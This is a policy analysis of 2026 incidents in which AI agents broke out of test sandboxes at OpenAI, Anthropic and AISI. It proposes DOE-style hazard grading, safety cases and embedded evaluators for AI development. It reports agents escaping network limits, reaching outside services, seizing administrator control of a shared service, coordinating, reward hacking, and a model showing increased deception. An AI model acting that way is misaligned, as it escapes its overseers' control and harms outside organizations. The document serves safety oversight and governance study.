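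The AISI runs also give a rough idea of how much isolation helps. With internet access, about one run in 12 went out of bounds, compared with one in 23,500 in Anthropic's review, where most environments were probably sealed. The tasks, models and definitions differ too much for a precise comparison, but Anthropic's low rate seems to be due more to working sandboxes than to the models' tendency to stay in bounds.

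### Misgraded, or graded correctly and badly contained

The testers may have under-classified the work, grading it by the isolation they intended and giving too little weight to what the models could do if that isolation failed. Or they may have understood the danger but built the containment badly, in which case better engineering would be enough and the grade would not need to change.

OpenAI's account gives the second explanation some support. The company had listed unauthorized internet traffic among the risks its controls were meant to prevent, and it says it had "tested and validated" the sandbox. The agents got out through previously unknown flaws. Anthropic also took the general danger seriously before July. In April it began a company-wide security effort and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. It described its own incidents as closer to an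 operational failure than a model failure.

But if the testers had ranked the work as high hazard, they would probably have checked the isolation before each test, watched the agents live, and stopped when an alarm went off. Anthropic did not verify that its partner's machines were offline. Anthropic, OpenAI and AISI all lacked live monitoring that could stop the agents in these tests, and OpenAI's staff let a run continue after the June alert. All three could have done better, since OpenAI and Anthropic were already monitoring other work more closely and AISI had tighter network controls elsewhere.

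Under-classification therefore better explains the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, and it largely accounts for the poor containment as well. A team that considers a test routine has little reason to add a second barrier. AISI also misgraded its work, but in a different way, because its judgment may have been right for the models it first considered.

Neither explanation covers everything. According to the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop, OpenAI concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment (the models pursued aims its staff did not want) as of security. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing their surroundings and cheating, and that both became more common during a run that contributed to the research model. Anthropic also decided by the end of August that its incidents were not only operational. A hazard grade for such a test would have to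 reflect both how skilled a model is and how it tends to behave when it gets stuck.

The best evidence would be documents from before July showing how each organization ranked its tests and why. The published accounts were all written later, when the authors knew the outcome and had reputations to protect. The outside investigation doesn't provide this evidence either. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and read about 1,300 agents' records, but their scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes. They also did not see OpenAI's report before it came out.

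### How the testers regraded the work

Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day its review found the first suspicious records. It restarted the internal ones after moving high-risk tests to stronger sandboxes and adding a program that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person. It now asks every outside organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to follow these rules:

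- Run tests without internet access by default, and verify this before each one.
- Under close supervision, have the model try to break out of the sandbox before the real test begins.
- Confirm that each task has a solution.
- State the limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" is better than "You do not have internet access", which may be false.
- Monitor every run live, and end any run that goes out of bounds.

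Anthropic justifies the stricter treatment on the grounds that hacking tests reward persistence and finding ways around obstacles, and that developers run them many thousands of times. This argument is based on hazard, and it was equally valid in April.

Anthropic also paused its higher-risk training environments, the simulated tasks in which a model practices and earns rewards, for several weeks. By 31 August it had resumed most of this training with a version of the new program in place. Some high-risk environments were still waiting for human review, and others for an updated version of the program.

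AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each test instead of allowing it by default. It is adding live monitoring and checks that tasks are solvable, and auditing past tests for similar behavior.

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it. Even lower-risk hacking tests could not restart automatically, and OpenAI approves the return of models job by job, with conditions on network access, instructions and monitoring. Its new security design gives every research job baseline protections and adds stricter rules for "high-risk or untrusted" jobs. OpenAI's technical report doesn't define "high-risk or untrusted", so outsiders cannot tell whether the stricter rules would now apply to a test like the one in July.

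OpenAI made a clearer change to how it handles alarms. After the most severe alerts, responders should pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Staff now need a reason to continue, whereas in June they needed a reason to stop. This is much closer to DOE's rule for a suspected error in a safety analysis.

After its August pauses, OpenAI restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported that month. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools until it was confident in additional safeguards. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents probed US government websites.

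Later in September, Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests. OpenAI held back a finished model because of its behavior, whereas in July it had treated a research model with looser protections as suitable for routine tests.

The September pause applied to work based on the model's capability and access to tools, regardless of how well isolated the job was supposed to be. Some of that work has probably restarted, since by November OpenAI had rules for monitoring and approving it, but it is unclear from the rules how much.

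## What proportional scrutiny of AI development would require

OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all tightened their controls after July, but an outsider still can't tell from their rules how much scrutiny a given experiment should get. DOE's method starts from an amount of radioactive material, so it can't be applied to AI in full, but six of the rules around that amount can be. Each of the six has drawbacks and faces at least one fair objection.

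### A unit to grade

DOE grades a facility, or a segment of one if no single accident could involve both that segment and its neighbors. For AI development, the job is a better unit than the model, because the same model can be harmless in one experiment and dangerous in another. A job is one training run, evaluation or internal deployment, together with its tools and network access. If a researcher gives the model a new tool, that is a new job and needs its own grade. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) similarly defines safety cases as arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy "in a given context".

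A developer could split one dangerous job into many small ones that each look harmless. DOE's independence test would address this, because two jobs would count separately only if agents in one could not reach the other through shared services, passwords or machines. In OpenAI's July test, the agents were supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found the same message board, so the whole test would have counted as one job.

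This answer is sound but hard to carry out, because research clusters usually share storage and software servers. Developers would have to either grade jobs that share systems together, at the level of the most hazardous one, or separate the systems. OpenAI has begun separating its systems by removing shared services that agents might exploit, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

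### The harm if every safeguard failed

The grade should reflect the unmitigated consequence, which is the worst result that could occur if the sandbox leaked, the monitors missed the problem and the model refused nothing. The developer should count its safeguards only afterwards, when it decides whether the job may go ahead.

Some jobs with capable models would still fall below the top grade, so the ranking would remain useful. DOE lets contractors consider the material itself, such as whether it is powder or solid metal, though they can't take credit for sprinklers. The closest equivalent in AI is whether the model can act at all. If a model only predicts text and no program acts on its predictions, there is nothing for a sandbox to stop. Weak models would also stay in low grades, since they could do little after escaping. Many tests of advanced models with tools would share the top grade,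 which seems correct after July.

Carmakers use a different method, which rates how critical a system is by the severity of possible harm, people's exposure to it, and controllability, meaning whether someone could step in to prevent the harm. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) applies this method to Google DeepMind's argument that a model was incapable of scheming (secretly working against its developer). The reviewers found that exposure could be high if Google used the system across Search, Android and Chrome. They were unsure about controllability because the model might get around oversight.

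For cars, controllability can lower a grade because a driver can often brake in time. DOE's rule suits AI better, since a scheming model would try to defeat the people meant to step in.

### The most that a job allows

DOE counts the largest amount of material a facility may hold, even if it usually holds much less. An AI developer would similarly grade a job by the most capable model it may use, the largest number of agents it may start and the longest they may work on a task. In July, OpenAI let some agents put in far more effort than its customers' agents can, so a grade based on typical use would have been too low.

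Researchers often ask for broader permissions than they need, which would inflate their projects' hazard grades, but they could lower the grades by giving some permissions up. A cap of 200 agents would work like a limit on the plutonium in a room, except that software can refuse to start another agent, whereas nothing at Tokaimura stopped the workers from pouring in the seventh batch of uranium solution.

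A firewall rule that restricts network access is a safeguard, so it can't lower the grade, but keeping machines physically disconnected from the internet could. A cap on agents can't lower the grade either if the agents could change it. OpenAI's agents gained administrator control of a shared service in July, so when setting the grade, a developer should count only limits that agents have no way to access.

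### A higher default for work without precedent

When DOE lacks details about a material, its 2018 standard assumes the form that gives the highest dose, and the contractor has to justify anything lower. Developers could do the same with a new model, training method or tool by grading the job one level higher than they otherwise would until they have tested that combination. One reason for this default is that developers often can't predict before a run what a model will be able to do.

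"Precedent" would need to mean only the same model with the same tools, under the same or tighter limits. AISI accepted open internet access based on the record of earlier models, which was weak evidence of how newer ones would behave.

The harder objection is that almost everything at a leading AI company is new, so the higher default would apply to nearly all its work. Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, could help developers decide which work is new enough to need the higher default. OpenAI wants to use the same measure for shared limits. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives the figures that OpenAI's chief scientist published, on a logarithmic scale where lower is better.

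| Log-perplexity | What OpenAI reports or expects |
|---|---|
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5 |
| About 0.91 | GPT-4 |
| Below 0.8 | Major new abilities in hacking and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | A model that began solving open mathematics problems |
| 0.68 to 0.7 | More major abilities expected |

A developer could apply the higher default whenever a training run is on track for a better perplexity score than any of its earlier models reached. Perplexity's main weakness is that companies can't easily compare their figures, but this matters less here because each company would compare a new model only with its own earlier ones. However, a model can gain abilities from step-by-step reasoning without improving its perplexity, so reinforcement learning would need another test of novelty.

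### Outside approval of a lower grade

DOE must approve any downgrade below HC-3. In AI development, someone outside the company would similarly have to approve any decision to move a job into the lowest grade. The company could raise a job's grade without approval. To keep the number of requests manageable, the reviewer could approve whole classes of routine jobs in advance, as DOE does with categorical exclusions.

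The reviewer should also grade the work independently. The DeepMind reviewers recommend this and suggest comparing the result with the developer's own assessment, which they could not do because DeepMind had not provided one. Independent grades would also give a regulator evidence of how often low grades are wrong, which is missing from the nuclear and biological cases.

The objection is that nobody outside the companies has enough staff, access and authority to do this. Embedded evaluators, described below, now have some of the access, but no outsider has the authority.

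### Change review for every job

DOE's Unreviewed Safety Question process does not cover facilities below Hazard Category 3, and this gap left contractors at Hanford and Los Alamos unsure what to do when they found errors. An AI developer should therefore include its lowest-graded jobs in its own version of the process. For each job, it would keep a short record of the assumptions behind the grade, such as which model and tools the job uses, how many agents it runs, and whether the machines are online.

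If a researcher wanted to change a condition on which a job's grade depended, the developer would regrade the job first. If someone discovered that an assumption was false, the developer would pause the job, tell the reviewer and evaluate the problem before restarting. Under this rule, OpenAI would have paused the hacking tests after the June alert.

Researchers change their compute jobs constantly, so a committee could not review every change. Most of the assumptions are settings in a file, so software can compare them with their recorded values each time a job starts and alert a person only when they differ. This would take less work than DOE's screening, where an expert has to read the safety analysis. It doesn't work for assumptions about behavior, such as agents not cooperating with one another, which the developer has to check by watching the agents.

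### An illustrative example: two training runs

The two runs below are invented, and their numbers are round. They show why the choice of measure matters.

The large run is pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The model has 500 billion parameters and trains on 34 trillion tokens (short pieces of text). By the approximation used for compute thresholds, training takes about 10²⁶ operations (6 × 5 × 10¹¹ × 3.4 × 10¹³). The model has no tools, and no program acts on its predictions.

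The small run applies reinforcement learning to an existing model of the same size that already has strong hacking skills. The developer gives the model a command line and a live internet connection. The run normally uses 200 agents at once but may use up to 2,000. The agents make 300,000 task attempts and write about 100,000 tokens in each, or about 3 × 10¹⁰ in total.

Generating text takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token, and training on it takes about 6. The small run does both, so it needs 8 × 5 × 10¹¹ × 3 × 10¹⁰ = 1.2 × 10²³ operations, about 1/850 as many as the large run.

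The example grades the runs by unmitigated consequence, using DOE's distinction between off-site, on-site and local harm. Off-site harm reaches other people or organizations, on-site harm reaches the developer's other systems, and local harm stays within the job.

| | Small reinforcement-learning run | Large pretraining run |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 1.2 × 10²³ | 10²⁶ |
| Grade by compute | Low | High |
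| What the model can do during the run | Run commands and use the internet, with up to 2,000 agents | Predict text |
| Worst harm if every safeguard failed | Agents break into outside organizations | The developer wastes the computing time and gets a faulty model |
| Grade by unmitigated consequence | Off site (highest) | Local (lowest) |

The order reverses, but counting the sandbox as a safeguard would hide this because the small run would then look local too. The testers in July made much the same mistake.

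The low grade for pretraining covers only the run itself. Thieves who stole the finished model could add tools and use it against anyone, so the developer would have to grade its storage separately, and probably high. The developer would also have to grade any test in which it gives tools to a half-trained version. Larger runs tend to produce more capable models, so the developer can use a run's compute to judge whether to prepare for stricter grades later.

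The two runs would also need very different paperwork. For the small run, the developer would write a full safety case before starting, and someone outside would approve it. It would cover:

- what the agents could reach if the sandbox failed
- what they might do when a task has no solution
- fixed limits on the model, the number of agents, the effort per task and the tools
- evidence that the isolation works, including a supervised attempt by the model to break out
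- who watches the run live, and who can stop it

A page or two would be enough for pretraining. The developer would record that no program acts on the model's output, where it stores the model, and which changes would require a new grade, such as adding tools or training on virus genomes. The run would still have to meet the legal duties that its compute triggers, but those duties would not cover the small run's main hazard, which depends little on that run's size.

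Stricter treatment of the small run would take little compute. In the example, generating the text takes 3 × 10¹⁰ pieces × 10¹² operations per piece, or 3 × 10²² operations. Monitoring would take 20 percent of that by OpenAI's estimate, or about 6 × 10²¹ operations, which is 5 percent of the small run's compute and less than a hundredth of a percent of the large run's.

OpenAI has partly adopted this logic, since its monitoring rule depends on capability and tool use rather than compute. According to Help Net Security, classifiers check the model's internal activity as it generates each piece of text, and automated investigators then examine anything suspicious. OpenAI also decided by November to train its most advanced models without live internet access, so it would no longer allow the small run as described if it used one of those models.

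### Safety cases for training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run for a frontier (most advanced) model. Ideally this would be a full safety case, though OpenAI acknowledges that it would be hard to make one as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The company made the proposal on 28 September 2026, eight days after an agent in one of its training runs got past internet restrictions.

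The safety case would cover how the training avoids teaching bad behavior, how the sandbox contains the model, and how monitors would catch a problem. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should keep tamper-proof records of what agents do, attack their own sandboxes to find weaknesses, and prevent the automated graders that score a model from seeing its step-by-step reasoning. A model rewarded for reasoning that looks good could learn to hide its real intentions from monitors.

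The approval process is stronger than the one that produced the July test. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese financial news article, describes the steps:

1. Another employee writes a dissent, looks for holes in the safety case and gives an independent view of the risk. The training team has to respond.
2. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case. Any one of them can veto the run.
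3. During the run, the system pauses the training automatically if nobody answers a priority alarm in time.
4. If someone finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI starts a plan to pause every affected run.

The last step resembles DOE's procedure for a potential inadequacy. People who want a project approved usually write its safety documents, and the dissent addresses this common weakness.

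The main problem with the guidelines is their scope. They cover only reinforcement learning, whereas the Hugging Face attack happened during an evaluation. They also cover only frontier runs, so a small run that gives an existing model new tools might not qualify. OpenAI's later rule for jobs in which a model acts as an agent closed much of this gap.

A second gap is that OpenAI's guidelines don't classify a run by hazard before requiring a safety case. A safety case does the job of DOE's documented safety analysis, but DOE sets the hazard category first to decide how thorough the analysis must be. Without that step, the same requirement could produce a long, careful case for a harmless run and a thin one for a dangerous run. In addition, only OpenAI employees have a veto.

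### Embedded evaluators

Until 2026, outside evaluators mostly tested finished or nearly finished models over a remote connection. They could learn what a model was capable of but could not check a sandbox or read an alarm log. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends placing evaluators inside the company, with access similar to that of employees who do the same kind of work. Nuclear, banking and meat inspectors already work on site.

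METR ran the first trial at Anthropic in March 2026. One person spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal agents and found several vulnerabilities Anthropic had not known about. This is good evidence that even a small outside team can be useful. The investigation at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack showed the limits of short visits. The evaluators could not question the model involved or look directly at infrastructure data, and they had so much to read that they had to give part of the analysis to AI agents, which often made mistakes.

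Anthropic has since gone further than OpenAI. In October it gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the access its own risk assessment teams have, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Customer data, legally privileged information and the designs of its models remain off limits. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly question a redaction.

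Anthropic is also developing three tiers of evaluators. First-tier evaluators do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Second-tier evaluators get more information and can publish without approval. METR is in the third tier. These tiers grade the evaluators' access rather than the work. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, started in the first tier although it reviews Anthropic's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, one of the most serious hazards the company assesses. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access after the review.

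At OpenAI, the four groups that signed agreements in November have narrower tasks, as Mowshowitz describes:

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could work against OpenAI without being detected | Four months, with limits on publishing what employees say |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run, although METR had proposed a broad survey |
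| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, and no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI chose METR's run by its size, and the example above shows why size can be a poor guide to hazard. The largest run may also be the most hazardous, but nobody outside OpenAI can check that without looking at the smaller ones. Mowshowitz also points out that none of the four groups will test whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which a regulator would normally check first.

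Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every three months, and escalation of serious concerns to the company's board. They also recommend targeted investigations after major changes or incidents, which would give outsiders a part in change review. They list unannounced visits as an option, and these would help most against deliberate concealment like JCO's. But their recommended minimum covers monitoring, security controls and model behavior. An evaluator with that access could also check a sample of low grades with little extra work.

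### The White House accord

Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of controls in the accord that six companies signed with President Trump on 29 September. A company monitors its models during training and deployment. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and so does an independent outside auditor or evaluator. A committee of the board receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems reported.

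The accord covers training as well as deployment, which is an improvement on rules that apply only at release. It also addresses the July problem by asking companies to ensure that their models do not break into systems in unintended ways. However, its four layers include no way to rank work by hazard, so each company decides where its auditors should look. The accord is voluntary and, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, names no common auditor or single testing method. Two companies could satisfy it with audits of very different depth.

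The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and those meetings could produce a more detailed scheme. Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan a separate standards body by early 2027, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. A sensible first task for that body would be to agree on a definition of a job and a set of grades.

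### Academic proposals for tiered review

Researchers have proposed several kinds of tiered review since 2025, but mostly for units larger than a single research job. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that companies notify the government of planned frontier training runs, later submit a risk assessment, and perhaps eventually need approval, as rocket launch operators do. It argues that a large run is expensive and takes a lot of planning, so sharing an assessment that the company already makes would be a small burden. This is persuasive for the pretraining run in the example, but the small run could start with little planning, and the government would not hear about it.

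*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes AI Assurance Levels for outside audits of whole companies. A level of assurance is how confident the auditor can be in a conclusion, so the levels describe how thorough the audit is. They could be combined with hazard grades, so that the most hazardous jobs get the highest level.

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) offers a single format for the reports on internal use that rules in California, New York and the EU call for. A company could list its graded jobs there, and regulators could ask why a particular job was graded low.

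*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) argues that outside checks mostly address narrow technical questions, such as what a model can do, and gives Irregular's hacking assessments as an example. An internal audit team responsible for checking test environments could have found the unintended internet connection on Irregular's machines by trying to open a web page.

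### Objections to transferring the approach

No formula like DOE's dose calculation links an AI model's skill or the number of agents to the harm they could do, but people often grade hazards without one. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) lists control banding among the tools that other dangerous industries use. Under control banding, a workplace that handles a chemical with no official exposure limit puts it in a broad band according to how toxic it is and how easily it gets into the air. Each band has a standard set of precautions. Biosafety levels work in much the same way, and DOE accepts a qualitative analysis for HC-3 facilities.

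Broad bands are enough to separate the two runs in the example, but they do not help with borderline jobs. Two careful reviewers could disagree about whether 50 moderately skilled agents could cause off-site harm. Without a calculation to check, they could not trace their disagreement to a specific input, the way DNFSB's staff traced one to the lung absorption classes. Perplexity would not settle the question because it does not measure harm. This problem has no adequate solution yet. Choosing the higher grade in doubtful cases is safer, but it gives up some of the precision that makes grading worthwhile.

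DOE asks what could escape from a building in an accident, but a training run can go exactly as planned and still teach a model to deceive people. The harm then comes months later, after release, and the run's grade would not reflect it. OpenAI partly addresses this by reviewing models for safety before internal use and before release. The reviews worked for GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI held back after tests showed that it was more deceptive than its predecessor. But they work only when the tests detect the problem, and some models may behave differently when they recognize a test.

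This objection limits the nuclear comparison. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes researchers who draw on domestic nuclear regulation as generally optimistic that AI rules can build on proven frameworks. Their optimism is reasonable for containment, where the two fields have similar problems, but less so for alignment, because AI systems, unlike plutonium, can learn.

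Review slows small experiments. A researcher who has to wait a week for approval may drop an idea that would have taken an afternoon to test. Some of these ideas would improve safety, so the delay can also do harm. OpenAI has acknowledged significant costs and delays from its tighter security, and it has had to prioritize safety work when moving projects to the new systems. Its halt after the September escape lasted 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site ITHome.

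Under a graded approach, most cheap experiments would need only a short record, because they use weak models or have no tools. For the others, a developer could borrow DOE's arrangement for shared research buildings and get one safety case approved for a well-isolated environment with fixed limits. Researchers could then run any number of experiments within those limits without further approval. This would be adequate for most work, but not for experiments that need a capable model with open internet access. AISI's experience suggests that those experiments should wait.

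The most serious objection is that companies grade themselves while competing with one another. Months before the Hugging Face attack, two employees warned OpenAI executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time, according to a New York Times report in DT Next, *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. A better grading method would not have changed that decision, because the executives already had the warning and put the schedule first.

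In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI says it paused training in September at a "real competitive cost," without knowing whether other companies followed comparable standards. It proposes shared standards, which would reduce the competitive disadvantage of being careful. Someone would still have to check whether each company applied them honestly.

Outside evaluators are the obvious people to provide this scrutiny, but Anthropic and OpenAI choose who evaluates them and negotiate the terms. METR said OpenAI redacted some findings from a pilot with METR and Redwood Research, according to *The Signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report in Mint. According to the same report, OpenAI fired three safety researchers it suspected of leaking information about model designs to an outside safety researcher. OpenAI says it fired them for breaking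 its rules on sensitive information, not for raising concerns. The researchers dispute this and fear the company will use the case to close a channel to independent oversight. Whoever is right, other employees now have a reason to be careful about what they tell an evaluator.

Illinois has gone further than the accord. Its SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party for a yearly independent audit of their compliance with the law's safety requirements, as Charnock and colleagues note. The developer still picks and pays the auditor, and a yearly audit would find a misgraded job only long after it had finished.

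Fully proportional scrutiny would require a public body that can refuse a low grade before a job starts, as DOE can when a laboratory wants to drop below HC-3. No such body exists for AI. DOE's reviewers for the pilot reactors had the power to refuse but worked under a deadline from the president, so an AI regulator would need both that power and some protection from pressure to approve. The evaluators now inside Anthropic and OpenAI may publish much of what they find, but their published terms do not let them stop a job.
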